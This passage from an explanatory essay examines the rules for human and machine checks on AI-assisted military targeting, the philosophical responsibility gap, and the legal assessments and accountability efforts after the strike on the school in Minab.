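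Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), summarising the Financial Times, reports that British officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. One official told the newspaper that adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop". That doesn't explain why a planner with a week to study a building should let software choose it as a target. Other NATO members are having similar debates.

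NATO's AI principles, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", clear human responsibility, and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. These are general commitments that each member has to turn into orders for its own forces.

China's papers for the Geneva talks support a ban on autonomous weapons but define the banned weapons very narrowly. In a 2022 paper, China listed five features of unacceptable autonomous weapons, including that no human intervenes during the whole task and that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous if people can suspend them at any time. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, adding a stop button would exempt it, even if the operator had no time to press the button. China thus expresses support for human control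 while remaining free to develop most of the systems that other countries are building.

### The Geneva decision

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. At its review conference in November 2026, the member states gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group will recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

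LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reports that more than 100 states wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons, and that Ukraine was among those that supported a binding protocol or were open to one. Russia obstructed stricter limits, and the United States did not support binding rules. Because the convention works by consensus, a few objections were enough to block agreement. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

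The experts begin with a draft that has already lost some safeguards. On the last day of talks in September, the US and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours removing provisions from it, according to Washington Post reporting summarised in Главком's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*. They removed requirements that systems behave predictably and reliably, and that a person verify AI-identified military targets before a strike. Each of the two delegations brought about ten lawyers, twice as many as other countries, and smaller delegations couldn't keep up with the edits.

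The verification rule's literal wording would also have prohibited a ship's automatic defences from firing at incoming missiles. An exception for defence against uncrewed weapons would have fixed this while keeping the rule for strikes on people and buildings.

Decision-support systems appear to fall outside the talks. Human Rights Watch defines autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets on the basis of sensor processing, without human input. Software that recommends people or buildings as targets for an officer to approve doesn't meet that definition. A treaty could therefore ban a drone that selects its own targets but not a system that recommends 1,000 targets a day to reviewers who have no time to check them. The deleted verification rule might have covered some decision-support software, depending on its wording.

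A majority of states could still negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as they did for anti-personnel mines in the 1990s. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument. The Red Cross's disarmament adviser argues that such treaties change how armed forces behave. But the United States and Russia never joined the mine ban, and five European countries near Russia decided in 2025 to leave it.

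### Layered checks and machine checks

| Text | Status | Human checks | Machine checks on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Binding | Several: states review weapons, planners verify targets, and commanders can cancel | Not mentioned, but may count as a feasible precaution |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binding within the Pentagon | Several, mostly before fielding | None |
| US targeting doctrine (2026) | Guidance that commanders normally follow | Several, through the phases of targeting | AI may corroborate target data |
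| NSPM-11 | Binding on US agencies | Testing, the chain of command and a yearly policy review | None |
| Senate defence bill | Not yet law | Operators, testers and an incident repository | None among the reported provisions |
| British policy | Binding within the ministry | "Appropriate" oversight, with the amount left open | None in that standard |
| NATO principles | Political commitment | Human responsibility and the ability to deactivate | None |
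| China's 2022 paper | Stated position | The ability to suspend a weapon | None |
| Geneva mandate | Two years to draft | Undecided | Undecided |

Several of these texts require more than a final human decision, but the checks they require mostly apply to the weapon. None of the texts requires the checks to use separate data, so a staff could comply with all of them and still repeat the error at Minab.

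The targeting doctrine comes closest to having machines check people's work. According to NDTV, it describes AI that would compare data from several platforms "to corroborate veracity of collected information". Such software could expose a mistake that an analyst made years earlier. The doctrine permits this but doesn't require it, and the reported passages don't explain what should happen when the software finds a contradiction.

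American policy doesn't seem to forbid stronger checks, as long as an officer can lift them. NSPM-11 defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, so a hold that nobody could lift would be hard to reconcile with it.

The duty to take feasible precautions could eventually make some machine checks compulsory. Once a headquarters has software that can compare a target list with current maps in seconds, it becomes difficult to argue that running it isn't feasible. An army without the software would owe less, and the duty would not oblige anyone to obey a false alarm. But a staff that switched the check off would need a better reason than saving time, at least for a building that had stood in the same place for years.

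## Who answers for a joint decision that causes harm?

After a strike kills civilians, people may want to blame someone, prosecute someone or make someone pay compensation. Each requires different evidence.

- Moral blame depends on what people knew or should have found out, what they could have done, and why they acted as they did.
- Criminal liability requires proof that a person committed a defined offence, usually with a particular state of mind. Intent means aiming at the result. Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, and negligence means missing a risk that a careful person would have noticed.
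- Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for crimes by their subordinates. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court (ICC), military commanders are liable if they had effective control of the troops, knew or should have known of the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.
- A state's duty to repair arises when its armed forces break international law. The state owes redress even if no court convicts anyone.

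A file might wrongly list a clinic as a depot. The pilot who bombs the clinic may be blameless and innocent of any crime, but the pilot's country still owes compensation to the victims' families.

Officers often use "command responsibility" to mean that a commander answers for everything a unit does. The legal doctrine is narrower: it requires a crime by a subordinate, and software can't commit one. If a drone hits a clinic because of a software fault and no soldier committed an offence, the doctrine doesn't apply. The commander could still be guilty of dereliction of duty, a US military offence. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* explains that this offence requires only a duty that the accused knew or should have known about, and a wilful or negligent failure to perform it.

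### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would do harm for which nobody could fairly answer:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it, which includes knowing how it is likely to behave.
2. Some machines keep learning from their surroundings after they leave the factory.
3. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict or control what such a machine will do.
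4. Nobody is therefore responsible for some of the harm it does.

Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, made a similar argument about war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. He argued that the programmers aren't responsible if they warned that the aircraft might make choices they had not intended, that the commander isn't responsible for a choice outside their control, and that punishing the machine would be meaningless. Because he also held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, he concluded that using such a weapon is wrong.

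It is doubtful that nobody is responsible for what a machine does just because its behaviour is unpredictable. Someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but is plainly to blame. Similarly, a commander who sends a poorly tested drone into a town is responsible for sending it. This reply doesn't cover a failure that careful testing gave no reason to expect, but an ordinary missile with a hidden fault can also kill people without anyone being to blame. Sparrow has to show that a machine's choice differs morally from a malfunction. That is easier to believe of the thinking aircraft he imagined than of software that misreads a map.

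Others reply that the state is responsible in any case, because international law attributes the acts of armed forces to their country. In principle, this lets victims claim compensation from the state. It does much less to deter an official from skipping a test, since taxpayers would pay the compensation.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argue that designers can prevent the responsibility gap. Their *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) sets two conditions. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts around it, so a drone meant to spare clinics must change course when it detects one. Under the tracing condition, the system's behaviour must trace back to at least one person who understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly blame them for its effects. That person can be an operator, a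 designer or a senior official.

Tracing is a sensible test to apply before buying a system. If nobody in the armed forces understands what an agent can do, the person who approves its use has already made a mistake. But understanding alone is little use to an officer who has 20 seconds for each target, so the test should also cover time and authority.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame for a technical system's failure can fall on human operators who had little control over it. In her analogy, they shield the system from blame as a car's crumple zone shields the people inside from the force of a crash. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot handed the aircraft to pilots who had little practice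 at flying by hand at that altitude. Much of the public discussion was about pilot error.

The first death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving test car, in Arizona in 2018, fits fairly well the pattern of operators taking more of the blame than their control over the system justifies. US crash investigators found that Uber's software had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She was partly at fault because she had been looking at her phone, but an operator can be at fault and still take too much of the blame.

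Suppliers have an interest in holding the operator responsible. Asked about the strike on the school in Minab, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that "a human made that final call, not Claude", according to Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026). Amodei was explaining why the strike would not have breached his company's limits on use, whether or not the military had used Claude. He may be reading those limits correctly, but that does not settle whether a supplier shares the blame when its software gives bad information to the person making the final call.

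### A warning that somebody dismissed

Mutual oversight gives people knowledge they would otherwise lack, which makes it easier to hold them responsible. It also creates a record with an operator's name beside a warning, which makes the operator a convenient scapegoat.

A command plans to attack a building listed as an ammunition store. An AI agent flags it because a recent map marks a clinic there. The operator dismisses the warning without opening the map. The commander's screen shows a dismissed warning about a clinic, and the commander approves the strike without asking why it was dismissed. The map is right, and the strike kills 12 civilians.

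In a second version, the flag is one of 300 that day. In a third, the operator forwards the flag, but a software fault keeps it from reaching the commander. In a fourth, the agent uses an old map and raises no flag. In the table, "installers" are the people who chose, configured and staffed the system.

| Version | Person | What they knew | What they could have done | What they may answer for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
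| One flag, dismissed | Operator | A recent map showed a clinic | Open the map, ask for a new image | Serious blame; dereliction, perhaps recklessness |
| | Commander | Someone had closed a warning about a clinic | Ask for the reason | Serious blame; dereliction, perhaps recklessness |
| | Installers | One person could close such a flag | Require a second reviewer | Some blame if exercises had shown careless dismissals |
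| One of 300 flags | Operator | There was no time to check them all | Report the backlog, check possible clinics first | Little, if they reported it |
| | Commander | Most flags would go unchecked, if anyone had reported it | Attack fewer targets | Probably the most blame; perhaps recklessness |
| | Installers | Roughly how many flags to expect | Add staff, rank the flags | Negligent planning |
| Flag never arrives | Operator | The map showed a clinic, and nobody had replied | Telephone the commander | Some blame if there was time to call |
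| | Commander | Nothing about a clinic | Ask whether any objections were open | Little, unless the fault was already known |
| | Installers | Perhaps that messages sometimes got lost | Test the link, block strikes until someone confirms receipt | Negligence, if a test would have found the fault |
| No flag | Operator | The record listed an ammunition store | Ask for a current image | Dereliction if orders required one |
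| | Commander | The age of the record, if the file showed it | Insist on newer evidence | Blame for approving an unverified target |
| | Installers | The age of the agent's map | Update it, or warn users about it | Negligence |

In the first version, a prosecutor would need a logged reason to tell whether the operator was reckless or negligent. Suspecting a clinic and not caring is recklessness, while assuming from long experience that the map was wrong may be negligence.

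With 300 flags, most of the blame belongs further up the chain of command. If each check takes ten minutes, one operator can complete 60 in a ten-hour shift and must leave 240. If one flag in 50 is correct, about five of the six correct flags will go unchecked. A commander who knows these figures and attacks everything on the list should expect to hit about five protected buildings, even without knowing which ones. An inquiry that looked only at the operator's dismissal of one flag would miss the commander's responsibility.

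If the agent's flag gets lost, everyone may have acted properly that day, and the mistake may have been made months earlier by whoever accepted the software without testing the link. The version in which the agent raises no flag looks most like a responsibility gap, but the planners still have a legal duty to verify the target, and people chose the map. There would be a real gap only if everyone had taken reasonable care, and in that case the deaths were an accident.

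In all four versions, civilians died and the building had protected status, so the state's duty to make reparation changes much less than the blame does.

False alarms also raise the question of compensation. Suppose an agent holds a strike on a real ammunition store for an hour, and shells from the store kill three soldiers. A commander who could have lifted the hold answers for leaving it in place. But whoever is morally responsible, the soldiers' families would have little chance of winning compensation in an American court. *Feres v. United States* (1950) generally bars claims against the government for injuries from military service. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) protects contractors that followed precise government specifications and disclosed the dangers they knew about.

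### How people may react to logged warnings

Prosecutors often struggle to prove what an officer knew, and a logged warning can make this much easier. Officers who know that warnings can be used as evidence may read them more carefully.

They may also start to obey every warning. An officer who dismisses a valid warning could face a court martial, while one who accepts a false warning will probably never hear about it again. Accepting every warning is therefore safest for the officer's career, even if most warnings are false and some of the cancelled attacks would have protected troops or civilians. Commands can reduce this pressure by also recording the harm caused by obeying false warnings, and by treating a specific, written reason as good evidence of care even when the decision turns out badly.

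Commanders may prefer to switch warnings off so that no record of them exists. Whether this protects them depends on the legal standard. Not having seen a warning helps a commander if a prosecutor must prove actual knowledge. It helps much less if the standard is what the commander should have known, and the decision to switch off the warnings can itself be evidence of recklessness. Logging that decision and who made it would discourage it.

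Civil aviation offers a partial model. American pilots who report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA programme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though crimes and accidents are excluded. An armed force could offer similar protection to people who report near misses, such as the last-minute removal of a clinic from a target list. That protection should not extend to fatal strikes, because victims are owed more than an effort to prevent future mistakes.

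Extra layers of review also create what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called "the problem of many hands". When five people approve a target, each can reasonably claim to have relied on the others. The remedy is to give each person a separate question to answer. An imagery analyst might certify that a photograph is less than a week old and shows no sign of civilian use. A lawyer might certify that the legal advice covers the final plan, and the commander might certify that no objection is still open. If the photograph turns out to be eight years old, the error can be traced to the analyst's certificate. But the analyst could then be blamed for an error they had little chance to catch, so the certificate should also state how much time they had.

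### What lawyers have concluded about Minab

Most published assessments conclude that the strike on the school broke the law of war. They differ on whether it was a war crime, mainly because they apply different standards to what the attackers knew.

Just Security's analysis dates from March, before much of the reporting on how the error happened. It finds that the school was not a lawful target, and that failing to verify a fixed site with current intelligence was a separate violation. It also notes a possible defence based on the United States' position that an attack is lawful if the attackers reasonably and in good faith believed the target was military. That defence depends on whether it was reasonable to rely on a record that was years out of date when anyone could check the building's use in commercial satellite images.

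According to Just Security, a war-crimes conviction is unlikely because the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and nobody in the targeting chain appeared to know that the building was a school. Just Security calls dereliction of duty a more realistic charge, but that offence covers only uniformed personnel, so the defence secretary and a software company's employees could not be charged with it.

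The analysis is less reliable on command responsibility. It describes the test as whether a commander knew of a violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it. The Rome Statute applies the "consciously disregarded" standard only to civilian superiors and holds military commanders to the stricter "should have known" standard. Applying the stricter standard may not change the outcome, because a subordinate must still have committed a crime.

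In September, a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to Common Dreams' *UN Experts Say US War Crimes Likely in Iran School, Sports Complex*, the mission held that the failure to update the data and verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". It concluded that the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly.

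Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* reports that the mission took the repeated hits as evidence that the school was the intended point of impact, and based its finding of recklessness partly on statements by President Trump and Hegseth that dismissed measures to protect civilians. The repeated hits show that the missiles went where people had aimed them, but not that anyone knew the building was a school. The statements are evidence of a careless attitude among senior leaders, but a prosecutor would still have to connect that attitude to the people who approved this target.

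"Reasonable grounds" is also a much lower standard than a criminal court uses. The mission's chair, Sara Hossain, told the Human Rights Council that the mission's report drew on 73 witness interviews, satellite images, videos and 75 documents from the Iranian government, according to UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026). The same evidence had to cover Iran's crackdown on protesters. The investigators could not enter Iran, and the United States did not answer their requests for information. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case.

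The main legal question is whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) counts both deliberate and reckless violations as war crimes, and Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, argues that even a mistaken attack may be criminal if recklessness led to it. This view has good precedent outside the Rome Statute. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2003, in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, that "wilful" attacks on civilians include reckless ones but not merely negligent ones.

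According to Amnesty International's *USA/Iran*, failing to identify the school would indicate gross negligence by the attackers, while knowing about it and attacking without proper precautions would be reckless. Later reporting suggests a case in between. Commanders reportedly set aside automatic alerts about old records, so they may have known that parts of the target list were unreliable without knowing about the school.

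That position is hard to defend when there are many targets. Suppose that a list has 500 old records and that each building has an independent 1% chance of having become civilian. Any one target is then 99% likely to still be military, but a commander who attacks all 500 without further checks has a more than 99% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of hitting at least one civilian building. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this as recklessness towards one particular school, but morally it seems close enough.

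The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* accepts that failing to take precautions isn't in itself a war crime, but finds the failure at Minab so obvious that the targeting staff could hardly deny accepting the risk. This inference is too quick, because the reviewers apparently relied on a record that described a military site.

*Yes, the Minab school case investigation is “complex”* (2026) objects that critics are alleging war crimes without key facts. That is a fair warning against accusing individuals, but a much weaker reason to withhold judgement on the state, whose duty to check the building doesn't depend on what any one officer thought. The United States also holds many of the missing facts. Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, wants an inquiry to examine all available information, however highly classified,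 including the munition, its fuse setting and the mission records. Such records could also show whether anyone looked at the effects of the first missile before the next one hit. If the missiles were all programmed in advance, there may have been no chance for a person or a machine to stop the second.

### Accountability so far

The US military upgraded its initial inquiry to a 15-6 investigation, which can lead to disciplinary sanctions, according to Prospect's *The weekly constitutional*. By early December 2026, the Pentagon had not published the results, and no charges had been publicly reported. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story from October, cites officials who said the report had been nearly complete for months. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was still under way.

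Congress has tried to force the Pentagon to release the report. The House committee's version of the annual defence bill would require release within 30 days of completion, so the Pentagon could delay by not declaring the report complete. The Senate committee's version is harder to evade because it would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the report.

The White House and the State Department rejected the UN mission's finding, which isn't legally binding, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press report in Gulf News. In November, Iran said it had begun legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries and was considering going to the International Criminal Court, according to Iranian state television as cited in *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian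 state outlet.

These cases will probably fail. US law bars claims against the government that arise from combat or in a foreign country, and European courts normally treat the acts of foreign armed forces as immune. Neither country belongs to the ICC. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction by declaration, but prosecutors could then also investigate Iranian officials, and the same UN mission accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity.

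The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, can order compensation without convicting anyone. In November it held Myanmar responsible for genocide against the Rohingya and ordered redress, as Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) describes. But the court needs both states' consent, which in that case came from the Genocide Convention. Iran would have to find another treaty that covers the strike, and the United States has withdrawn from the 1955 treaty of friendship that Iran used in earlier cases.

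Past American errors suggest that discipline and payments are more likely than trials. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had confused it with a Yugoslav arms agency. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that an intelligence officer had doubted the target and telephoned colleagues beforehand, but the warning didn't stop the strike. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six, and the United States paid $4.5 million to the victims and their families and $28 million for the building. After a US aircraft destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, because it considered the attack unintentional.

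Iran has obtained compensation from the United States before. In 1989, it sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655. The United States settled in 1996, eight years after the deaths, and agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability.
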